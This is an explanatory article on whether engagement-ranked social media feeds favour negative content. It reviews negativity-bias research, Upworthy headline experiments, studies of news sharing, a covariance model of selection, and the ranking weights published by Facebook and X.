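# Do engagement-ranked feeds select for negative content, and how can that be measured?

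## What are negativity bias and engagement-based ranking?

Negativity bias is people's tendency to attend to, remember and weigh negative information more than equally strong positive information. In engagement-based ranking, software estimates how likely a user is to click on, like, reply to, share or keep watching each post in a social media feed or news app, and puts the posts with the highest combined estimates at the top. If bad news holds attention better than good news, and feeds promote whatever holds attention, then feeds may be more negative than the posts they select from.

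A feed selects for negative content when its ranking gives negative posts more exposure than a stated baseline would. A common baseline is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Negativity bias is an average tendency with many exceptions, and a typical ranking formula contains no term for whether news is good or bad.

### The psychology of the bias

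Two review articles from 2001 gave the idea its current form. *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) describes a general principle that negative events are, in most situations, more noticeable and more powerful than positive ones. It divides this principle into four forms. Negative potency means that a bad event weighs more than a good event of the same objective size, as when losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Negativity dominance means that a mix of good and bad events feels more negative than the sum of its parts. For example, someone might find losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good, yet still feel that a day with both was bad. The third form, steeper negative gradients, is that negative events may grow worse faster as they approach than positive events grow better, though Rozin and Royzman thought the evidence for this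 was minimal. Negative differentiation means that people have a richer vocabulary and more elaborate ideas for bad things than for good ones. Potency probably matters most in a feed, where separate posts compete for a moment's attention.

In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) surveyed research on relationships, learning, memory and many other topics, and reported that bad things affect people more strongly than good ones, with hardly any exceptions. They explain this by evolution. Someone who overlooks an opportunity may regret it but usually suffers nothing terrible, while overlooking a danger even once can be fatal, so ancestors who paid closer attention to threats would have left more descendants.

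In one experiment from that review, the psychologists Felicia Pratto and Oliver John showed people personality adjectives, such as "honest" and "sadistic", in coloured ink and asked them to name the colour. The meaning of the word was irrelevant to the task, so any delay suggested that the meaning had drawn some attention. People took longer to name the colour of words for bad traits, although they said afterwards that they had ignored the words. In a second study, participants were twice as likely to remember the bad traits as the good ones. A third study varied the proportion of good and bad words to test whether bad words stood out only because they were unusual, and the difference remained.

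Researchers who argue that negativity bias exists also accept that it has limits. Rozin and Royzman called it "far from universal" and pointed to evidence for the opposite tendency. For instance, people use positive words more often than negative ones and report more positive experiences. They credited the psychologist Guido Peeters with a way to reconcile the two tendencies, which is that good events are more frequent but bad events are more urgent, so it makes sense to expect good events while watching for bad ones. Baumeister and colleagues also allowed that many good events can outweigh a single bad one.

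### Reactions to real news

Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, measured bodily reactions on six continents to real news broadcasts, which are more realistic stimuli than coloured adjectives. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019), 1,156 people in 17 countries each watched seven BBC World News reports in random order. The team recruited outside the usual student population, including at marketplaces in Ghana and on a construction compound in India. Sensors recorded skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and heart rate variability, which the researchers treated as a sign of attention. On average, both were higher during negative reports.

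Participants varied widely around the average. Roughly two in five showed no negativity bias or reacted more to positive reports, and the country they lived in explained little of the variation. Soroka and colleagues concluded that the bias helps explain why news that seeks an audience tends to be negative, and that positive news has a larger potential audience than editors usually assume.

A replication in the Netherlands is another reason for caution about the size of the effect. In *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) showed participants four of the same clips and obtained usable data from 97 people. Negativity raised skin conductance by a standardised 0.019, which was less than half the original estimate of 0.042 and not statistically significant. The two estimates are compatible, and the pooled data still give a small positive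 effect, but the original study supplies about 94% of the pooled observations. Dubèl and colleagues also noted that the original effect was significant in only nine of the 17 countries. The safest reading is that negative news arouses people slightly more on average, with wide variation.

*Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection*, which draws on surveys in the United States, Canada and Sweden, found that some people are more prone than others to choose negative stories. Part of this difference appears to persist over time, but circumstances also matter. A feed that learns each user's habits could therefore show more bad news to some people and less to others, without relying on a bias that everyone shares.

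### Is it a general law?

In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, the philosopher Jennifer Corns (2018) argues that psychologists should abandon the principle in its general form. She objects that nobody has settled what "good", "bad" and "stronger" mean, so almost any difference can count as support. Baumeister and colleagues, for example, treat slower processing of bad information as a sign of its strength in one place and faster processing as a sign in another, and a hypothesis supported by opposite results cannot fail a test. Corns adds that many of the findings have rival explanations. An insult from a partner may affect someone more than a hug because it was unexpected, or because it reveals more about the partner, and neither explanation assumes that bad things have a stronger effect simply because they are bad.

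The objection weakens the universal law more than it weakens narrower claims. The colour-naming experiment tested a definite prediction with a definite measure, and the result could have gone the other way. Still, the point about expectation has experimental support. In *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, Sperlich and Unkelbach studied how a neutral image becomes more or less likeable when it is paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. Earlier data on this kind of learning showed no negativity bias. They suspected that this was because a typical experiment uses equal numbers of good and bad images, whereas bad events are rarer than good ones in ordinary life, so they changed the proportions. In the version described in In-Mind's article *Negativity Bias*, one group saw four shapes paired with pleasant pictures and one with an unpleasant picture, and another group saw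 the reverse. Across a set of studies with 785 participants, the rarer kind of picture had the stronger effect, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. The pattern did not carry over to a second set of studies, with 1,200 participants, in which people judged whole groups.

In Pratto and John's third study, however, bad words held attention whatever their share of the list, which suggests that badness itself attracts attention. This does not settle the question, because bad things had still been the exception in participants' lives outside the study. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026), a formal analysis of the dispute, calls the two families of explanation valence-driven and distinctiveness-driven and describes the theory as contested. If bad news attracts attention largely because it is unusual, it should lose some of its advantage in a feed that is already full of it, but this limit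 would not apply if people are drawn to badness itself.

### Negative, arousing, outraged, toxic and harmful content

People debating feeds often confuse several properties of a post. One of these is valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the content is. A notice that a retired teacher has died has negative valence, but it evokes sadness, a low-arousal emotion, and it blames no one, uses polite language and harms nobody.

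Arousal is how activating an emotion is. Anger and fear are high in arousal, but so is joy at a last-minute goal in a cup final, so content can be arousing without being negative. In the Dutch replication, viewers rated the negative clips as far more unpleasant than the positive ones, but they rated the positive clips as more arousing (6.45 against 4.76 on a nine-point scale). Because the two properties can differ in this way, some researchers score both. *News source bias and sentiment on social media*, for example, sorts content into four classes by whether it is positive or negative and whether its arousal is high or low.

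Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, expressed toward those held responsible. Because anger is unpleasant and activating, outrage normally has negative valence and high arousal, but many negative or arousing posts contain no outrage. Outrage does not require abuse or harm. For example, a tenant may use strong but civil words and accurate facts to condemn a landlord who left a building without heating all winter.

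Toxicity means rude, insulting or threatening language. Researchers usually score it with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. A classifier given only the words may well mark "Happy birthday, you ugly old idiot" as toxic, even when it is an affectionate message between close friends and expresses neither sadness nor outrage.

A post is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off, for instance through fraud, injury or a dangerous false belief, whatever its tone. A post recommending salt-water gargling as protection against COVID-19 can be positive in valence and courteous, but it may still lead a reader to skip precautions that work.

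The reverse case, in which accurate bad news does good, is at least as important. A flood warning is unpleasant to read and may save the reader's life. Shabahang and Weber (2025) argue in *How should we approach negative news in the media?* that negative news keeps people's picture of threats up to date and can prompt collective action. They cite a longitudinal study that linked news avoidance to greater belief in COVID-19 misinformation, including the claim about gargling. That link does not prove that avoidance caused the false beliefs, but it is a reason not to assume that a less negative feed is automatically better. Evidence that an algorithm promotes negative posts is therefore not enough to show that it promotes abuse or does harm.

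### How a ranked feed works

Platforms differ in their details, but they usually build a feed in the same sequence of steps. When a user opens the app, the system first assembles a candidate pool, the set of posts it will choose from. The pool may include recent posts from accounts the user follows and strangers' posts that similar users have liked. A platform may hold many millions of posts, so a fast and fairly crude search narrows them to a set small enough for a slower model to evaluate one by one.

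That slower model then estimates, for every post in the pool, the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions, such as liking, replying, sharing or watching to the end. It bases these estimates on what the user did before, what similar users did, and how people have responded to the post so far. Many systems also predict unwelcome outcomes, such as the user hiding or reporting the post.

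Next comes a weighted sum. The platform assigns each action a weight, multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The following invented example compares a friend's photograph of a new vegetable garden with a report that the council will close a library.

| Action | Weight | Garden photograph | Library closure |
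|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 4% |
| Share | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Hide | −20 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| **Score** | | **0.33** | **0.52** |

The library report ranks higher, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photograph and four times as likely to hide the report. If the platform cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, the photograph would rank higher, with a score of 0.24 to the report's 0.16. The formula has no term for whether a post is positive or negative. It favours bad news here only because this user tends to reply to it and the platform gives replies a large weight, and with other habits or weights it would favour good news.

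After ranking, final filters typically remove posts that break the platform's rules, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. They may also prevent one author from filling the screen. These filters can change how negative the feed is, for example by removing graphic violence that users would have spent a lot of time watching.

In the last step, the system records what the user does with the posts it displayed, and engineers use those records to retrain the model, which turns the sequence into a loop. These records cover only posts the system chose to show, so they give little evidence of how the user would have responded to the rest. They also include users' actions but not their reasons. An angry reply and a grateful reply both count as replies, unless the platform analyses the text or asks users what they want to see. Users' answers, known as stated preferences,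 can differ considerably from what their behaviour suggests.

### Where negativity can enter

The ranking algorithm is only one of three places where a feed can become negative. The earliest is publication. In a week of war or natural disaster, even a chronological feed will fill with bad news. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that newsrooms favoured drama and negativity long before social media, and that ranking systems now reproduce and often intensify this preference.

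Users' own choices can also bring negative posts into a feed. The accounts they follow shape the pool of candidate posts, and the posts they open or answer shape the algorithm's predictions. The algorithm then decides which of the available posts appear near the top and which the user never reaches. Noh and Soroka, in *Negativity Biases Online*, could study both choice and ranking because their data, from about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews over six months, record both the stories the app displayed and the stories users opened. A count of the negative posts on a user's screen would not, alone, show whether they came from the publishers, the user's habits or the ranking.

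## Do people click, share and comment more when news is negative?

Sometimes they do, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the site, the audience and whether people are clicking, sharing or commenting. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a publisher randomly assigns readers different headlines for the same story. Counts of likes, comments and shares on social media cover far more posts but are harder to interpret.

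### Headline tests at Upworthy

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used records of headline tests at Upworthy to find out whether negative words attract clicks. Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, became famous for headlines that spread quickly on social media. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones by showing them to different visitors at random. After the researchers removed tests that did not vary the headline, 12,448 remained, with 53,699 headlines, over 205 million views and about 2.8 million clicks.

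The team counted positive words, such as "love", and negative words, such as "wrong", with a standard dictionary and divided each count by the length of the headline. A phrase like "not happy" counted as negative. Their statistical model had roughly this form:

log-odds of a click = baseline for the story + b₁ × share of positive words + b₂ × share of negative words + controls

Each story has its own baseline, so the model in effect compares headlines for the same story, and an exciting topic alone cannot produce the result. The model also controls for the headline's length, its reading difficulty and how long Upworthy had been running tests. The estimate for b₂ was 0.015, which means that a headline whose share of negative words was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5% higher odds of a click.

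For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise clicks from 139 to about 142 per 10,000 views. That increase may be useful to a publisher with millions of readers, but other features of a headline can matter much more. In one test, a headline with the negative word "crushed" had a click rate of 1.10%, while another for the same story, with the negative word "troubling", had a click rate of 0.66%.

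The result is unusually trustworthy for this field. Robertson and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods before they received the main data, and they got similar results with two other dictionaries. Upworthy also marketed itself as a source of positive news, so its visitors had not obviously come for bad news. But the tests only varied the wording of a story, so they cannot show whether people prefer stories about bad events to stories about good ones. Upworthy also randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so if its editors tended to write negative headlines more vividly, the vividness may account for some of the extra clicks.

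The team also scored the headlines for four emotions. They had predicted that anger, fear and sadness would raise clicks and that joy would lower them, and they were right about two of the four:

| Emotion | Change in the odds of a click, per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Anger | No detectable effect |

The data were too imprecise to rule out a very small effect of anger. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the view that arousal drives clicks, because sadness is low-arousal and fear is high-arousal. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear matter more for sharing, which is public and affects a person's reputation, than for clicking, which is private. The emotion scores matched human judgments only loosely, so these small differences are less certain than the overall result.

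Upworthy headlines with more moral words drew fewer clicks, and negative words increased clicks less when moral words accompanied them. But an exploratory analysis linked a combined score for outrage to more clicks, so it is unclear whether outrage increased clicks on the site.

### A fault in the archive

These results depend on readers having been randomly assigned to headlines. In 2024 Matias, a Cornell University researcher who had published the archive with colleagues in 2021, reported that assignment was probably not random in some of the tests. Another scholar had noticed that headlines in the same test sometimes had suspiciously unequal numbers of views. The problem affected tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, about 22% of the archive.

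The most likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages so that a site can handle many visitors. It seems to have stored one version of a tested page at a time and shown it to everyone until the copy expired, although it should have stored every version. Lunchtime visitors might therefore have seen one headline and afternoon visitors another, so any difference in clicks could have come from the audiences rather than the headlines. The cache belonged to an outside company and left no trace in Upworthy's own code, so Matias could not confirm this explanation.

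Matias and colleagues alerted the seven teams that had published causal research using the archive, and the teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests. None of the findings changed materially. Robertson and colleagues' results were "nearly identical in all respects", and so were those of a second team, which had also found, in 24,333 pairs of headlines, that negative emotion words raised clicks.

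The result held up partly because most of the tests were sound, and enough remained that losing a fifth made little difference. The fault also probably added mostly noise, since there is no obvious reason why a cache that switches headlines by the clock would show the negative ones to readers who were more likely to click.

Other checks on the analysis also support the finding. According to *Headlines with a negative twist boost the consumption of online news* (2023), two teams separately reached almost identical results from the Upworthy data before they merged their papers. However, all these checks use data from a single website between 2013 and 2015.

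### Headline tests at 398 other platforms

The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* analyses more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world and reports that negative language had no average effect on engagement. The effect varied widely between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained the differences. Negative wording seems to attract readers on some platforms and put them off on others.

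Five experiments with 8,369 participants tested whether readers' goals could explain why negative language affects engagement differently across platforms. Participants typically imagined wanting either credible or enjoyable news, or reported which they usually look for, and then rated how likely they were to read articles with various headlines. Those who wanted credible news tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, and it made them less willing to read on, even when the topic was important to society. For those who wanted enjoyment, negative language sometimes made a headline more appealing. If this explanation is right, platforms differ because they attract audiences with different goals.

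This explanation is less certain than the field result, because participants rated their intentions without clicking on anything, and an imagined goal may not work like a real one. It could still explain the contrast with Upworthy if visitors went there mainly to be moved or entertained, but nobody has tested what they wanted. For an unstudied news site, the average of zero across 398 platforms is a better first guess than the 2.3% from one unusual website, though platforms differ so much that this guess could be badly wrong.

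### Shares, comments and reactions

Social media platforms also record users' public actions, and two large studies of these actions reached seemingly contradictory results.

In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) collected 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Post and the New York Times. They counted the Facebook and Twitter (now X) posts that linked to each article, about 579 million in all. Negative articles appeared in 1.91 times as many posts as positive articles with similar characteristics.

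The team reached that figure using doubly robust estimation, which uses two models to adjust for differences between the two groups of articles. One model uses features such as an article's length and date to predict how often people will share it, and the other uses the same features to predict whether it is negative. The method works if either model is right, but neither can adjust for a feature that nobody measured. The estimated effect was 0.646 on a logarithmic scale, and e^0.646 is about 1.91.

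Negative articles had more posts for all four newspapers on both platforms, but the size of the difference varied a great deal. They had 98% more posts on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter, or 61% more on Twitter with retweets included. Watson and colleagues speculate that Facebook's algorithm promotes negative articles more than Twitter's did, but they had to collect data from the two platforms in different ways, which makes the comparison unreliable.

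Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain. Negative posts drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, but shares did not differ significantly. The gap was slightly wider for political posts, at about 17% for reactions and 18% for comments. Negative posts made up roughly an eighth of all posts and attracted a similar proportion of the engagement, between 10.2% and 13.1%.

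### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in at least four ways that could affect the result.

| | Watson and colleagues | Talaga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who posted | Any account that linked to an article | The outlets' own Facebook pages |
| Actions counted | New posts containing the link, and retweets | Reactions, comments and shares |
| What "negative" is compared with | Positive articles, with no neutral class | Neutral and positive posts together |
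| Share of items classed as negative | 29% to 42%, depending on the newspaper | About 12.6% |
| Main controls | Year, month, weekday, length and reading difficulty, with topic in a further model | Outlet, country, day and whether the post was political |

Watson and colleagues count a share when a reader copies a link from the Guardian's website into a new Facebook post. Talaga and colleagues do not count these shares, because their data cover only engagement with the outlets' own posts. Both studies could therefore be correct if readers spread a negative article widely themselves while the outlet's post about it drew an ordinary number of shares. Who writes a post may also affect how people respond to negativity. *Negative sentiment and congressional cuetaking on social media* reports that negative Facebook posts by candidates for the US House of Representatives in 2020 drew more likes and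 comments. A politician's followers may welcome an attack on an opponent more than a newspaper's followers welcome a report of a train crash.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Watson and colleagues did not study comments or reactions. The studies can disagree only about shares, where one found a large increase and the other found no clear difference. Bad news might also draw fewer reactions without being any less interesting, since many people hesitate to "like" a report of a death even if they read it to the end. Facebook offers "sad" and "angry" reactions, but Talaga and colleagues' data combined these with likes, so a larger fall in likes could have hidden a rise in angry reactions.

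A third difference is the classifier. Watson and colleagues used a dictionary to score each article's words and called the article negative if the average was below zero. Even an article on a dull subject will almost always score slightly above or below zero, so many of their "negative" and "positive" articles may have been close to neutral. Talaga and colleagues trained a language model on examples that people had labelled, and it labelled far fewer items negative. It was also applied only to the text of the post, usually a headline and a sentence or two, whereas the dictionary was applied to the whole article. The two studies' categories of "negative" news would therefore overlap only in part even if neither classifier made errors.

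Controls matter because important news is often bad news. After a terrorist attack, newspapers publish many negative articles and people share news of every kind more than usual. An analysis that adjusts for the month but not the day may attribute some of that extra sharing to negativity. Talaga and colleagues adjusted for differences between days and between outlets, which removes much of this problem, but they could not adjust for each story's importance relative to others that day. The Upworthy tests avoided this by keeping the story constant, and the effect was much closer to zero than to 91%.

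Talaga and colleagues attribute the disagreement to earlier research looking at too few outlets. In their sample, negative posts did better than other posts at some outlets and worse at others, so a study of a few newspapers could easily find a strong effect in either direction. The four newspapers in Watson and colleagues' study may be unrepresentative in this way, though the effect there was positive in every comparison. The difference in who posted is perhaps more likely to be the main cause, because it means the studies measured different behaviour. Testing this would require counting both readers' own posts and shares of the outlets' posts for the same articles.

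Neither study could adjust for how many people saw each post. Engagement totals depend on the size of the audience as well as on how each person responds:

expected number of shares = number of views × probability of a share per view

Facebook's ranking algorithm influences how many views a post gets. If it showed negative posts to fewer people, those posts would get fewer reactions even if each viewer was just as likely to react. Talaga and colleagues argue that if platforms prioritised negative posts, those posts should attract at least as much engagement as others, so their results should ease concern about the algorithm. The results are some evidence against a strong preference for negative posts, but they are indirect, because a lower response from each viewer could offset extra views. The headline tests avoid this problem because they measure clicks per view.

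### Anger, incivility and the other side

Some kinds of negative news seem to attract far more engagement than others. *News source bias and sentiment on social media* separates high-arousal from low-arousal content in about 30 million posts that 182 US news sources published on Twitter between 2011 and 2020. To compare sources of very different sizes, the team ranked each post by reposts among the same source's posts from that year. A post at the 60th percentile had at least as many reposts as 60% of the others.

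| Content of the post | Average difference in repost rank |
|---|---|
| High-arousal negative | +3.3 percentiles |
| Low-arousal negative | +0.7 percentiles |
| Low-arousal positive | −1.3 percentiles |
| High-arousal positive | −1.6 percentiles |

News that was both high-arousal and negative was reposted more. Arousal alone does not explain this pattern, because exciting good news was reposted least. The advantage was about 1.5 percentiles for politically balanced sources and more than five for the most partisan sources on both the left and the right. The link between partisanship and high-arousal negative content was clearest in political news and absent from sport, health and crime news.

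The outlets posted these themselves, as in Talaga and colleagues' study, so differences in who posts cannot fully explain why studies disagree. But the platform, the measure of negativity and the mix of sources all differed, and the effects were small. A rise of three percentiles would move a typical post from the middle of its source's output to just above it.

Negative political stories may do well partly because of whom they are negative about. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) searched 43,932 headlines from the Upworthy tests for language about group identities. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, identity language alone raised it by 5.9%, and the two together raised it by 9.9%, which is close to the sum of the separate effects.

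The target of the negativity made a much larger difference. Negativity about an out-group, a group to which the audience does not belong, raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the audience's own group. The experiment draws on the same archive as Robertson and colleagues' study, so it does not show whether the finding holds on other websites, but Watson and colleagues found a similar pattern in shares. In seven of their eight combinations of newspaper and platform, negativity was associated with a larger increase in sharing when an article was mainly about politicians from the side the newspaper opposes, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Some of the extra clicks and shares that negative news receives may therefore reflect interest in criticism of opponents rather than in bad news generally.

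Researchers also need to separate incivility from negativity. In *Negativity vs. Incivility*, Kim (2026) used language models to label both in 13 years of posts from 1,493 partisan US Facebook Pages. Negative posts drew more "Angry" reactions but fewer likes, "Love" reactions and shares. Uncivil posts drew more engagement of several kinds, fairly consistently throughout the period. A researcher who combined the two could easily conclude that negativity is popular when the engagement was due to incivility.

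The split between "Angry" reactions and likes also supports the suspicion that combined totals hide opposite effects. It does not explain why shares fell on these Pages when high-arousal negative posts had more reposts on Twitter. One possible explanation is that partisan Pages post a lot of bad news that is too mild to rouse readers, but the published comparison does not test this.

Hostile political videos also seem to attract more engagement. *Negativity drives engagement on political TikTok* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which political videos tended to get more engagement when they criticised the opposing party or used emotionally charged or uncivil language. This held for both liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning accounts, with some differences between them. Like the other studies of social media posts, this one shows only a correlation. Accounts that attack opponents may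 also have more devoted followers or post about more dramatic events, which could explain some of the extra engagement.

### How general is the effect?

There is no good evidence that people everywhere engage more with negative news. The evidence for higher engagement is strongest for hostile or arousing political content, particularly when it is about the opposing side and shown to a partisan audience. For ordinary news, negativity may have no effect on clicks on average, and may well reduce approving reactions.

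Earlier research reviewed by Watson and colleagues had mixed results. Negative titles spread further on Reddit, but in a study of Dutch articles, positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did. Positive New York Times articles were more likely to reach the newspaper's list of most emailed stories. During election campaigns in Albania and Kosovo, negative Facebook posts by news organisations received fewer shares, reactions and comments. Most of these studies looked at one platform or one country, so it is hard to tell which difference between them explains the mixed results.

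Experiments that ask people to choose between stories also give conflicting results. *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames* (Trussler and Soroka, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants interested in politics were more likely to pick negative stories, and people's choices did not match the preferences they stated in a survey. People who argue that readers complain about bad news but secretly want it often have this kind of evidence in mind.

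Andersen and Shehata (2025), in *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity*, found the opposite. In their choice experiment over time, people preferred news stories that emphasised positive aspects of Swedish schools to ones that emphasised negative aspects. The researchers had registered the prediction that people would prefer the negative stories. Participants also tended to choose news that matched what they already believed, so those who thought badly of schools were more likely to pick bad news about them.

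That finding offers another reason why audiences differ. A person who believes that crime is out of control may choose a negative crime report because it agrees with that belief, but also choose a cheerful report about the local hospital. Participants' beliefs about schools became more positive after they read stories of both kinds, so the experiment did not produce a downward spiral. Andersen and Shehata attribute this change to the information in the stories. The experiment covered only one subject in one country, and many people may hope for good news about schools.

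The effect can also change over time. *The Paradox of Negative News* proposes that people pay more attention to negative news at first but may avoid it after they have seen a lot. On the partisan Facebook Pages that Kim studied, the link between negativity and most kinds of engagement weakened over the 13 years. On Twitter, the repost advantage of high-arousal negative posts grew by about 0.4 percentiles a year between 2011 and 2020 among the more balanced news sources, but stayed about the same among the more partisan ones. An estimate for one platform may therefore not hold for another, or for the same platform a few years later.

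## When does ranking by engagement make a feed more negative?

Ranking makes a feed more negative when the more negative posts in a user's candidate pool get more exposure than the rest. A general preference for bad news is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The outcome also depends on which actions the platform counts, how it weights them and how much of the pool the user sees.

### The arithmetic of selection

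Suppose a pool contains n posts. Post i has a negativity score zᵢ and an exposure eᵢ, the number of times people see it. The mean negativity of the pool, z̄, counts every post once. The mean negativity of what people see counts every post once per view:

mean negativity seen = (e₁z₁ + … + eₙzₙ) / (e₁ + … + eₙ)

Dividing the top and bottom by n turns this into the mean of e × z divided by the mean exposure, ē. Subtracting the pool's mean then gives:

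mean negativity seen − z̄ = (mean of e × z − ē × z̄) / ē = Cov(e, z) / ē

The expression in brackets is the covariance of exposure and negativity, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. Evolutionary biologists use the same identity in the Price equation, with offspring in place of views.

If four posts have negativity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and get 10, 20, 20 and 50 views respectively, the pool's mean negativity is 2.5, but the mean over the 100 views is 3.1. The difference of 0.6 equals the covariance between negativity and views (15) divided by the mean number of views per post (25).

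The difference is positive when more negative posts tend to get more exposure. Its size also depends on how much posts vary in exposure and negativity, because the covariance equals the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations. The difference is zero under any ranking if all the posts are equally negative, or if the user scrolls through the entire pool and sees each post once. It can be large when a few posts get nearly all the views.

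The calculation should use one user's pool at a time. If the people who scroll most also follow the most negative accounts, adding everyone's views together gives a positive covariance even when no algorithm ranks the posts. A chronological feed also has a covariance, because it favours the newest posts, which may be unusually negative just after an earthquake. To compare a ranked feed with a chronological feed drawn from the same pool, a researcher would subtract the chronological feed's covariance term from the ranked feed's.

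### A small difference can matter little or a lot

About 12.6% of the news posts in Talaga and colleagues' study were negative, and each extra negative word in an Upworthy headline raised clicks by 2.3%. Suppose that a pool has the same share of negative posts, that these posts get 2.3% more clicks, and that a feed gives each post exposure in proportion to its clicks. The negative share of what people see is then:

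(0.126 × 1.023) / (0.126 × 1.023 + 0.874) ≈ 12.9%

Someone who sees 100 posts a day would see one more negative post about every four days.

A ranked feed does something harsher, however. It sorts the posts by score and shows only the top of the list. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that negative posts score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average, and that the cut-off admits 1% of the other posts. The cut-off is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average for other posts but only 2.23 above the average for negative ones, so about 1.3% of the negative posts get through. The same small advantage matters more as the cut becomes stricter:

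| Share of other posts admitted | How many times as likely a negative post is to get through | Negative share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.08 | 13.5% |
| 10% | 1.19 | 14.6% |
| 1% | 1.30 | 15.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.39 | 16.7% |

Selecting about 1% of candidate posts is realistic. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the ranking code X published in August 2026, the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and displays 35.

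The advantage of 0.1 standard deviations is an assumption, and a 2.3% lift in clicks may be smaller than that. If the standard deviation of click rates were half the average click rate, the lift would equal about 0.05 standard deviations. An advantage large enough to notice in a headline test can therefore be small compared with the other differences between posts.

Personalisation can make feeds more negative on average even when users have no average preference for negative posts. For example, two users, Ana and Ben, might share the same pool, with a cut-off that again admits 1% of the other posts. If negative posts score 0.3 standard deviations higher than other posts for Ana and 0.3 lower for Ben, they make up 23.5% of Ana's feed and 5.9% of Ben's. The mean of the two feeds is 14.7%, above the pool's 12.6%, because a strict cut-off adds more negative posts to Ana's feed than it removes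 from Ben's. An average effect of zero, such as the one across 398 news platforms, therefore does not rule out selection if individual readers differ.

### The weights can reverse the direction

As with the garden photograph and the library report, the weight of a reply can decide which post ranks higher. Suppose that 4% of viewers like a negative post and 0.5% reply to it, while 5% like any other post and 0.3% reply. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as r, the scores are:

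negative post: 0.04 + 0.005r

other post: 0.05 + 0.003r

The negative post ranks higher only if 0.002r is greater than 0.01, so a reply must count more than five times as much as a like. With a smaller reply weight, the same algorithm, trained on the same users, would make the feed less negative than the pool it draws from.

Facebook has changed such weights substantially. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen, that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a share without added text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. The Washington Post reported from the same documents that Facebook had begun counting emoji reactions, including "angry", as five likes each in 2017. Facebook cut the weight of the angry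 reaction to four likes in 2018 and to zero in September 2020.

These changes could reverse the order of two posts. Suppose one post is likely to get three fewer likes than another but one more angry reaction. The first post ranks higher if an angry reaction counts as five likes and lower if it counts as nothing. Negative posts on the partisan Pages that Kim studied similarly got more "Angry" reactions and fewer likes.

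### What X's published weights reveal

Twitter, now X, published its ranking formula in spring 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this as the first time a major social media platform had done so. According to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the formula gave a reply 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A reply was therefore worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author then engaged with it.

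X released a new version of the code in January 2026 and published new weights in August, which reduced the value of an ordinary reply to 5 points, the same as ten likes. With the invented rates above, the negative post would score about 34% more than the other post under the 2023 weights and about 13% more under the August weights.

The weights have since changed again. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by an X user called Mick, lists the values after a release in early December 2026. Mick reads each release with the help of an AI model, so the December figures below are less certain than an official list. The August figures come mostly from Social Media Today, which summarises a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code.

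| Predicted action | Points, August | Points, December | In likes, August | In likes, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Block | −31 | −31.2 | −62 | −44 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Mute | −59 | −58.8 | −118 | −83 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

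Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would double every score. Between August and December, X raised the penalty for "not interested" by 29% and the value of a like by 42%, so the penalty shrank relative to a like, though it grew relative to a copied link. If an ordinary reply still counts for 5 points, it is now worth about seven likes, close to the break-even point of five in the invented example.

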